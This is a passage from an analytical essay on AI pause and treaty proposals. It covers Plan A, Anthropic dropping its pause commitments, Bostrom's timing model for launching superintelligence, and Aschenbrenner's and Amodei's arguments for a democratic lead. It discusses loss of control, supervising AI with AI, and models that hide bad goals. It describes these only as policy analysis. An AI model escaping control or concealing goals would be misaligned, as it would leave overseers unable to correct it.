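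The most extreme version would dismantle the chip factories. That would get rid of most of the overhang, at great expense, but it would also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips might be the most powerful on Earth if the rest of the world had given up advanced chips, but it would not matter much in a world full of large, inspected data centres.

### Work that moves elsewhere

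Belrose also expected a pause to drive research towards less careful people. Illegal labs would rent computing power abroad, the researchers who cared least about safety would leave for companies in other countries, and governments outside the agreement would encourage AI investment to overtake those inside it.

This could happen whether alignment is easy or hard, but it assumes that some important countries have not joined. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, Alexander complains that public debate has mostly not moved past critics' false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. Belrose did consider a worldwide pause, but thought each country could gain too much by refusing to sign or by cheating.

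Easy alignment weakens this objection by making the people who carry on less dangerous, as with a half-successful moratorium. But it also strengthens the objection by making a wide coalition harder to build. A government that fears losing control of its own AI has a selfish reason to stop, even if it doesn't trust its rivals. Without that fear, stopping mainly means giving up something useful in the hope that others will do the same. China would still have one selfish reason to join Plan A because, as Alexander mentions, it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. The United States, being ahead, would have less reason to offer one.

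The Washington Free Beacon doubts that any treaty would work. Five countries had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The piece mostly credits American promises to defend allies for keeping the number that low. But nine nuclear powers after more than half a century is a fairly good result for a treaty and alliances working together, and supporters of an AI treaty can pursue both. The piece also notes that Chinese hackers have already used an openly available model to attack Taiwanese government websites. That is a strong objection to trying to contain today's hacking abilities, but it is little evidence about whether governments could prevent the training of much larger models.

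Cheating is a more serious problem. Plan A estimates, according to Alexander, that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both figures come from people who favour the plan, and nobody has tried this kind of inspection. Easy alignment would also make cheating more tempting, because the fear of losing control might otherwise deter a government from building a secret military AI.

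Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to show each other that they were reducing their bomber fleets. Somebody suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord suggests that two sides might similarly destroy AI chips in matching numbers. This would reduce known stocks but would not reveal hidden ones, so it could only supplement inspections.

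### A pause that never ends, or ends too soon

Belrose also objected that enforcing a pause, even one that every country joined, might require institutions so powerful that they would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. The problem gets worse because training a given model takes less hardware each year. Alexander, who supports Plan A, concedes that stopping this trend completely could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of the economy.

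Alexander is more worried that a pause would end too soon. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, three years after it was suspended over tensions about Ukraine. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI deal achieved nothing before it collapsed, the race would start again, so Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two. It rejects Plan S for the same reason, although it sympathises with it. In the comments on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one reader asks why campaigners shouldn't use the current political momentum to get a complete shutdown, and another answers that a deal against all AI progress can't last for millennia.

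The two fears are compatible, because they concern different kinds of agreement. A weak agreement will probably collapse, while one strong enough to last for generations may be hard to end. Ord thinks a long moratorium might become easier to maintain as people come to regard it as normal. Countries have not needed inspectors in every laboratory to prevent human cloning, because hardly anyone wants to do it. With a similar norm against superintelligence, a moratorium would need less policing. But that norm would be harder to sustain if people thought superintelligence would be obedient and could cure their diseases.

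Evidence that new systems obey their operators would not be enough to end a ban based on legitimacy or society's readiness, just as it would not be enough to end a ban meant to prevent misuse. Supporters could always say that the public had not really consented or that society needed more time. So the bans that depend least on alignment being hard are also the most likely to continue indefinitely. Lawmakers could set an expiry date and require a new vote to extend the ban. Supporters would then have to make the case for continuing it, which reverses the burden of proof that Ord wants.

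How long an agreement has to last also depends on how far away superintelligence is. Plan A forecasts it in 2030 if nobody intervenes. Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world is 2038. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on November 27, 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. If the later dates are right, a deal signed in 2030 might constrain very little for most of a decade and collapse just as it began to matter. But a 20 percent chance before 2029 is too high for governments to delay acting until the timing is clearer.

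### One company pausing alone

In February 2026, the argument about work moving elsewhere led Anthropic to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. The company reasoned that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

Its critics think this reasoning excuses too much. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the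 organisers also cited the dropped commitments. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, similarly criticised a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim found it much weaker than a rival bill, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

Anthropic is right that a company that pauses alone loses its influence over the frontier and may delay superintelligence by only a few months. But every company in the race can make the same argument, including the least careful, and continuing is also the most profitable choice. The argument also gives Anthropic no reason to oppose a binding rule that would stop its competitors at the same time, so the weakness of the draft law damages its position more than the dropped promise does.

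If alignment were known to be easy, a promise to pause for safety would rarely take effect, and dropping it would matter little. Anthropic cannot use this argument to defend dropping its promise, because its head of alignment science says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

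## How long to wait when safety work goes quickly

Even if governments could stop AI development whenever they liked, they would still have to choose when to restart it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares this choice to that of a patient with heart disease who needs a dangerous operation. If the patient waits, a better surgeon may become available, but the disease may kill the patient first. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. A delay can make the launch safer, but people will die during it whom an earlier launch might have saved.

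The calculations count only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future. Most critics of the paper object to its use of the person-affecting view. The choice of view can determine whether the calculations favor no delay or a delay of more than a decade.

### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the model allows only two options, launching superintelligence today or never. Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. If the risk stayed at that level, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

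Let P be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives a 1 − P chance of living 1,400 years, so it raises life expectancy if (1 − P) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true whenever P is below 97 percent.

The general formula uses yearly death rates, m0 before the launch (1/40) and m1 after it (1/1,400). It also includes the quality of a year of life before and after, q0 and q1. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

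P < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

If life after the launch were twice as good as now, the limit would rise to 98.6 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives and made them no better, the limit would be 33 percent.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that the 97 percent is only the risk up to which launching increases life expectancy under these assumptions. Some readers had taken it as the risk he finds acceptable. The figure also leaves out the option of launching later. A patient who would otherwise certainly die, and so would accept an operation with a 90 percent risk of death, should still wait a year if the risk will then be 50 percent.

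### When waiting stops paying

In the next version, safety research reduces P at a steady proportional rate, k. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of the launch, but it also gives people a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch happens. The formulas in the paper's first appendix imply that these two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

If the risk is above P*, it is better to wait until it falls to P* and then launch. The wait from a starting risk of P0 is ln(P0/P*)/k years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

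If k = 0.1, the risk falls by a little under 10 percent of its current value each year, and P* is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent. A starting risk of 5 percent is already below that, so the best delay is zero. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is about 9.5 years.

At the end of those 9.5 years, the launch still has almost a one in five chance of killing everyone. Another year of research would cut that chance by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived if the launch had happened at the start of it, so those losses would roughly cancel out the gain in safety.

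Waiting ends when the risk reaches P*, and each year's progress brings it closer to that level. Repeating the calculation every year therefore does not postpone the launch for ever, as one commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared it would.

The table below gives some of the delays Bostrom calculates. He states progress as the percentage by which the risk falls each year, so his figure for a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress is 9.4 years instead of 9.5.

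| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | No delay | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | No delay | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in the top right cell. A commenter who rebuilt the model got 31.4, and the formula agrees.)

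The longest delays are warranted when the starting risk is high and safety progress is slow. If progress is fast, a shorter delay is enough to finish the work. If progress is very slow and the risk is moderate, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

Easy alignment could take two forms. If known methods already work, the starting risk of losing control is low, as in the left-hand columns. If those methods need modest extensions, the risk might start high but fall quickly, as in the bottom rows. Neither supports pausing for decades for the sake of alignment, if we count only existing people.

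### Discounting, better lives and caution

People often care less about benefits far in the future. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years about 18. This lowers the limit in the launch-now-or-never case from 97 percent to about 44 percent, so the paper's most quoted number depends heavily on valuing the distant future as much as the present.

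Discounting changes the best launch date less when safety work makes progress. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, discounting lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. Even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately at every level of risk, because people would also have more to lose if the launch went wrong. At this rate of progress and discounting, such a future would justify an immediate launch only if the starting risk were below about 34 percent.

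A higher discount rate can also bring the launch forward. If life after the launch is twice as good, raising the rate from 3 to 5 percent shortens the delay from 6.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

Bostrom then accounts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, which suggests that they value each extra year less the more years they have. With a mild version of this preference, taken from health economics studies, the wait lengthens from 6.7 years to 8.4.

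These adjustments hardly matter if safety work goes quickly. When the risk starts at 50 percent and halves every year, the delay is between 3.2 and 3.9 years in all four versions. But if safety work is slow, with a starting risk of 80 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, discounting alone raises the delay from 14 years to 76. The model is therefore much more informative when alignment is tractable than when it is very hard.

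### Getting to AGI quickly, then pausing

In the model so far, people could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom next separates the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from the time until somebody deploys it at scale. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, but he does not define the term or distinguish it sharply from superintelligence.

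Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, so he assumes they reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once they have the actual system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, and at 25 percent a year for the following year. By then the easy problems are solved, so progress drops to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and then to 2 percent.

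Suppose AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 50 percent risk, and research reduces this risk by 10 percent a year, to about 30 percent when AGI arrives. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years, exactly as long as the period of fast progress, and lowers the risk to about 15 percent. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the best pause is 3.6 months, and if it is 1 percent, there should be no pause.

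If someone could also make AGI arrive sooner, the best plan at a starting risk of 50 percent would be to get AGI immediately and then pause for about four years, which means launching 11 months before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Not hurrying would be better only at starting risks of 80 percent or more.

This turns Belrose's argument about learning from capable models into a schedule, and it has the same weakness of relying on assumed rates of progress. Nobody knows whether access to AGI would make safety research several times faster. If it didn't, there would be less reason to hurry towards AGI, though someone who thought the risk was already low would still want to.

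The plan also needs someone who can race to AGI and then pause. Developers who race may arrive with rivals just behind them. Bostrom considers a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive, because it ends when a competitor catches up and needs no new regulator. But he puts current leads at a few months, which might be enough for a 3.6-month pause but not for one of 1.3 or four years. Longer pauses would need governments, and he lists more than a dozen ways those pauses could go wrong.

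In the last version, nobody knows the risk when AGI arrives, which might be anything from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by a further fifth, and a system with a 30 percent risk fails its test 30 percent of the time. The best policy is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't.

In one scenario, AGI is available at once and the true risk is 1 percent. If people knew the risk was that low, they should launch immediately. Because they don't know, the best policy delays the launch by 1.4 years on average. So even if alignment is easy, some delay may be worthwhile until people have good evidence that it is.

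### Risks that easy alignment leaves in place

Bostrom writes mainly about misaligned AI, but the formula applies to any way a launch might kill people. He notes that P can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so a war certain to kill a tenth of the population would mean a P of 10 percent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is easy enough to leave only a 1 percent risk, but that misuse and war bring the total to 21 percent. The best delay then depends on what waiting does to that total:

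- If waiting cuts the whole risk at k = 0.5, or about 39 percent a year, P* is 4.6 percent and the best delay is about three years.
- If waiting cuts only the 1 percent that comes from misalignment, a year gains at most one percentage point and costs nearly two, so there should be no delay.
- If waiting cuts nothing, there is no reason to wait, because 21 percent is far below 97.

Two people could therefore agree that alignment is easy and that AI is still very dangerous, but disagree about whether to pause. A 21 percent risk that nobody can reduce gives less reason to wait than a 10 percent risk that falls quickly.

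Waiting could add to the danger if AI just short of AGI helped people make biological weapons or set off a major war, because more people would die each year before AGI is launched. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, where AGI is already available and carries a 20 percent risk, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months.

Medical progress would have the opposite effect. He thinks waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, since most people alive now would still be alive to benefit. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely this is, although he models the speed of safety research in great detail. The complaint is fair, because ordinary biomedical research aided by today's AI might extend lives without anyone launching a superintelligence.

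A seizure of power fits the model badly because it need not kill anyone. It could lower the quality of life after the launch, but 1,400 years is so long that this makes little difference. If each of those years were worth a tenth as much as a year today, the launch-now-or-never limit would still be 71 percent. The formula also requires the quality of life to be positive, so it cannot represent a life worse than death.

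One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thought the paper's main mistake was to assume that everyone would share the benefits. He or she expected powerful people to align AI with themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another asked why we should expect everyone to live longer, since average life expectancy would hardly change if only a few thousand billionaires did. Bostrom leaves the question of who gains most outside the paper's scope. That is a large omission when the model is applied to easy alignment, which makes humanity more likely to survive but doesn't spread the benefits any more widely.

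### Old people, young people and people not yet born

The best launch date varies even among people alive today. Assuming a 50 percent risk again, with k = 0.1, the formula gives a delay of less than a month for somebody with ten years left to live and 13 years for somebody with 60 years left. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because old, sick or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

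Future generations pull much harder in the other direction. A delay costs humanity as a whole far less than it costs the people who happen to be alive. Each of us has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in the next year, on the model's average, but other people will be born and humanity will carry on. If the future could be extremely long, losing a few years of it hardly matters, and the main cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Call this yearly chance s. The risk at which waiting stops paying is then

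P* = s / (s + k)

Suppose that s is 0.1 percent, another invented figure, and that k is still 0.1. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 1 percent. A starting risk of 5 percent justifies a delay of 16 years, compared with none for existing people. A starting risk of 50 percent justifies 39 years instead of 9.5.

By the end of those delays, another year of waiting lowers the risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point. For people alive today, that is far too little to justify a 2.5 percent chance of dying. Waiting may still be worthwhile if the future could contain vastly more people than the present. Bostrom himself made this argument in 2013, writing that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

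Most earlier models reflect this wider view. Bostrom describes one by Binder (2021) that weighs the danger of the launch against the background danger in much the same way. Jones (2024) asks how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI helps them live longer.

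Counting future people does not always favour waiting. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with other threats to humanity, and tends to increase it if AI is comparatively safe. In the formula, raising s from 0.1 to 1 percent a year raises P* to about 9 percent, so a 5 percent starting risk again justifies no delay. Someone who cares about future generations could therefore want superintelligence soon if they think alignment is easy and engineered pandemics are likely.

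Most people probably hold something between the two views. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent yearly progress, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch fell from about 19 percent to 6, and existing people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. But about a quarter of them would die during the wait, and the average greatly understates how much those people would lose.

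Another critic imagined earlier generations using the same reasoning. If medieval rulers had believed in an elixir with a 5 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, following the launch-now-or-never formula would have meant using it, and we would probably not exist. With discounting, they would have declined because 1,400 years would be less attractive to them, but the calculation would still leave out everyone born later.

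Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a sound moral outlook and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. That seems right, but it is far from showing that governments are indifferent to extinction, and even a little concern about extinction is enough to add years to the delay.

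### Consent and other things people want

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent in the paper. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Haggstrom asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also worries that politicians and AI executives will take the results as advice, and he holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work.

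He also doubts that the model measures what people want. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a chance of living to 1,000. He cites no survey for this, but if he is right, launching at a 19 percent risk for people's own good would be an extreme form of paternalism.

Critics on LessWrong similarly argued that people want their children to flourish, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis, but left it to possible future work on reducing the risk of extinction.

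He addressed the question of who should decide by comparing the paper to medical advice, which can inform patients about risks while leaving them the final choice. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the practical question is how people can improve it. Haggstrom could accept that and still insist on a vote. A year spent consulting the public is pure loss in this model because it doesn't lower P, so anyone who thinks consent matters has to add its value separately.

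## The argument for a democratic lead in superintelligence

Bostrom's model has a single decision-maker, who can wait without anyone else launching first. Governments cannot count on that. The best-known argument for getting to superintelligence first is in Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on superalignment at OpenAI. He thinks the United States and its allies must build it before China does, with enough of a lead to do so carefully.

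### Aschenbrenner's premises

His argument has five premises:

1. Whoever leads in superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.
2. China can compete for that lead.
3. An authoritarian government that won could make its rule permanent at home and impose its will abroad.
4. A treaty to restrain the race would break down.
5. People can solve superalignment, but they may need extra time at critical moments.

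He concludes that an alliance of democracies should win, with a lead of about two years.

Aschenbrenner's model for the military premise is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. In a 100-hour ground war, the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided bombs and better sensors.

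A two-year lead in AI could matter as much as the coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War only if AI greatly speeds up weapons research. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, about the size of the coalition's advantage, while a two-month lead equals less than two years. He thinks even a few months could be decisive if AI improves itself from roughly human level to far superhuman in that time. He also thinks superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them, by tracking submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and building missile interceptors in huge numbers.

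In 2024 he rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those of second-tier American companies, but he thought China could catch up by building more chips and power plants than the United States or by stealing American algorithms and models. Chinese factories could already make AI chips that were only two to three times worse value than Nvidia's. He expected electricity to be scarcer than chips, and over the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought better algorithms might soon help American companies as much as a computing cluster ten or even 100 times larger, but that the companies' security was too weak to protect either the algorithms or the finished models.

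The fear of permanent dictatorship comes from the prospect of robot soldiers and police that would never rebel, the same machine loyalty that worries Barak. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and he prefers democracy because he wants to preserve the competition and error correction through which people might find them. This reasoning counts against permanent rule by anyone, including Americans.

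He relies on a lead instead of a treaty because he thinks cheating would be more tempting with AI than it was under the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The Americans and Soviets each had thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained the cheater little. If a few months' head start on superintelligence were decisive, cheating would gain the cheater everything, and each side would fear that the other was about to cheat.

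### Where solvability enters

Situational Awareness' *Superalignment* essay describes controlling AI much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable problem. Like Anthropic, Aschenbrenner expects human feedback to stop working once people can't judge what an AI produces. He still expects researchers to "muddle through" in two stages.

In the first stage, they would align systems somewhat smarter than themselves. As in Plan A, they would use AI to help supervise AI and would monitor its written reasoning. They might also train a model to be honest on questions whose answers people can check, then study whether it stays honest on harder ones. Aschenbrenner sees a "pretty reasonable shot" of this mostly working.

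In the second stage, researchers put millions of copies of these trusted systems to work on aligning the next generation. This stage worries him much more than the first. The jump from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI might take less than a year, and by the end the systems might no longer reason in English. People would be relying on AI for evidence that AI was safe. Experiments can partly show how well automated alignment research works, but his argument assumes that it can work if people manage it well.

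Managing it well may take time, which the lead would provide. For example, he suggests a six-month delay in the middle of the rapid progress to get more assurance about safety. The leader could also move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to aligning it. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. He expects the United States to race ahead without any margin for safety if its lead is only two months, but thinks a two-year lead would let it stop to get key decisions right and still win.

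How much a lead helps safety therefore depends on how much extra work alignment needs. The table assumes that the rival continues at the same speed, does none of this extra work and steals nothing.

| Extra time alignment needs | Leader starts two months ahead | Leader starts two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | Finishes two months ahead | Finishes two years ahead |
| Six months | Skips the work or finishes four months behind | Finishes 18 months ahead |
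| Five years | Skips the work or finishes almost five years behind | Skips the work or finishes three years behind |

A longer lead makes the leader's own AI safer only when alignment takes a moderate amount of extra time. Even then, finishing first does not stop a careless rival from finishing later. Aschenbrenner wants the winner to offer China a deal once China can see it has lost. The winner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

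If alignment is easy, the leader doesn't need to delay to solve it, so a two-month lead is as good as a two-year lead for alignment. Most of the argument still holds, because it isn't mainly about misalignment. Aschenbrenner writes that misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI, and that he worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and lasting authoritarian rule. But the case for a long lead then has to rest on power over rivals, or on time to prepare for those other dangers.

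The argument for a democratic lead fails if nobody can align superintelligence within the time the lead provides. The AI would command the new weapons instead of the winner, and no dictator could use the AI to stay in power. An American victory would be no better than a Chinese one, and racing would only make the disaster happen sooner.

The main argument that treaties would break also fails, because a government gains nothing by cheating to build a system that will overthrow it. But governments act on what they believe, so if the Chinese leadership wrongly thought it could control superintelligence, it would still be tempted to cheat. An American president persuaded by Aschenbrenner would be tempted too.

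### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits to countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the competition. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they seemed to have when the Soviet Union collapsed.

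In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei defended limits on chip exports, which many people thought the releases had proved a failure. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips. Smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred billion. If China got the chips, both it and the United States would have such AI. If not, the United States and its allies would have it alone for a while, and might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

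*The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, links the lead to safety much as Aschenbrenner does. Amodei writes that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. But he argues that denying them chips would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully, while a common legal framework would restrain the companies racing one another within democracies. He doesn't think the buffer could last more than a few years, because China would eventually make its own chips.

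In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses, which could assign, for example, 10 million to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. He says a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He also describes the coalition in more detail. Its members would stay sovereign but share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend one another and coordinate their safety rules. They would have to reject AI-powered repression, and he proposes separate safeguards against abuses by democratic governments. The first members would be democracies, but other countries could join by meeting the standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

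Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagree about what holds China back. Aschenbrenner thought China could make good enough chips, so he put more weight on electricity and on protecting secrets. Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei would also make China different offers. Aschenbrenner would promise noninterference, leaving the Chinese government free to entrench itself at home, one of the outcomes he fears. Amodei would require China to give up AI-powered repression to join, and he hopes a free flow of information will gradually favour democracy everywhere. His offer is better for Chinese citizens but worse for their government, which would weaken its own hold on power by accepting.

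Amodei's view of speed has changed. In 2024, the entente strategy included "scaling quickly". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed principles for legislation. Seeking a lead is consistent with slowing down later, but only if the lead is big enough.

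### Tegmark's suicide race

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued against the entente strategy. He considered the race to AGI a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either finishes, rather than an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. His reason was that developers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He also argued that if the West scaled quickly, China almost certainly would too, and both would cut corners on safety.

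He thought most alignment work taught models not to say bad things, when it needed to stop them from wanting bad things. He compared this work to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views.

Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Governments would set safety standards for AI as they do for medicines and aircraft. AGI would be like an unapproved drug, and its developers would have to quantify the risk of it escaping control. Tegmark thinks each country would adopt such standards to protect itself. The United States and China could then press the rest of the world to follow.

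This objection challenges Aschenbrenner's fifth premise but does little to challenge the other four. If alignment were easy, AGI would count as tool AI by Tegmark's definition, and developers could apply for approval. The race would then be an ordinary arms race with a winner. It could still end in war, but not because both sides had lost control of the AI.

One commenter on the essay thought the main crux was whether losing control of AI is a bigger danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50 to 75 percent if nobody intervened, well above the chance of an AI catastrophe. Though the estimate is a guess, these are the right two risks to compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trying for a lead reduces the risk of permanent authoritarian rule by 30 percentage points. If it also adds 40 points to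 the risk of losing control, it is a bad choice for anyone who thinks the two outcomes are equally terrible. If alignment is easy, it might add only one point, which makes the attempt look much better. The result then depends on whether the 30-point reduction is realistic, which depends on the military premise.

### Would the better AI win a war?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the dangers of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates them. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination, since wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals, logistics and allies.

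The Gulf War supports this objection better than it supports Aschenbrenner's argument. The coalition won with weapons it had already built in large numbers and trained its soldiers to use. At first, a country that is ahead in AI has only better designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will automate the factories too, and that the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year until it can outproduce anyone. That could happen, but it would take years, and a lead of a few months might run out first. Hacking is the main exception, because an attacker can disable an enemy's systems without building anything.

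In his argument about DeepSeek, Amodei warned that China might pull ahead of the United States even if the two countries had equally good AI, because of China's large industrial base and its ability to direct more talent and money to military uses. If industry matters that much, it could also make up for a small American lead in AI.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, which are a harder obstacle. A country that has them can deter an attack as long as it might still be able to fire a few. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A government might also hesitate to use nuclear weapons against a swarm of drones. And if a rival took over gradually through surveillance and propaganda, there might never be a clear moment to retaliate.

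Nobody has shown that AI can undermine nuclear deterrence, and Amodei admits that deterrence might hold, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. The risk that it could fail is a good reason for every nuclear power to protect its weapons better. It also means that pursuing dominance could provoke a preventive attack from a rival that fears losing its deterrent.

Another objection is that countries could counter drones with drones and cyberattacks with cyberdefence. Amodei answers that this works only for a country whose AI is about as good as the attacker's. If he is right, democracies need to avoid falling far behind, but they don't necessarily need to dominate. He also wants more than a balance because a small lead might grow as AI builds better AI, and because countries in a stable balance could still repress their own people.

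Bauschard also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories and allies. Easy alignment would solve the technical part of that problem, since such an AI would follow its operators, but it would not determine which Americans those operators would be.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 differ enough that each side can cite one in its favor. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 percent. The Chinese state owns China Daily and favors reports of a narrowing gap.

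By December the gap looked much wider. Qi (祁, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports the latest scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47, which is 28 percent lower.

Much of the change came from a revision to the test in late October, when Artificial Analysis added more realistic software engineering, scientific research, harder reasoning and more private questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. Qi, who runs an AI business, thinks the new version is fairer because what matters now is whether a model can work alone on complex problems for a long time. If Qi is right, Chinese models are close behind on familiar tasks and further behind on difficult ones. The difficult tasks matter more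 here because they resemble the research that would produce superintelligence and new weapons.

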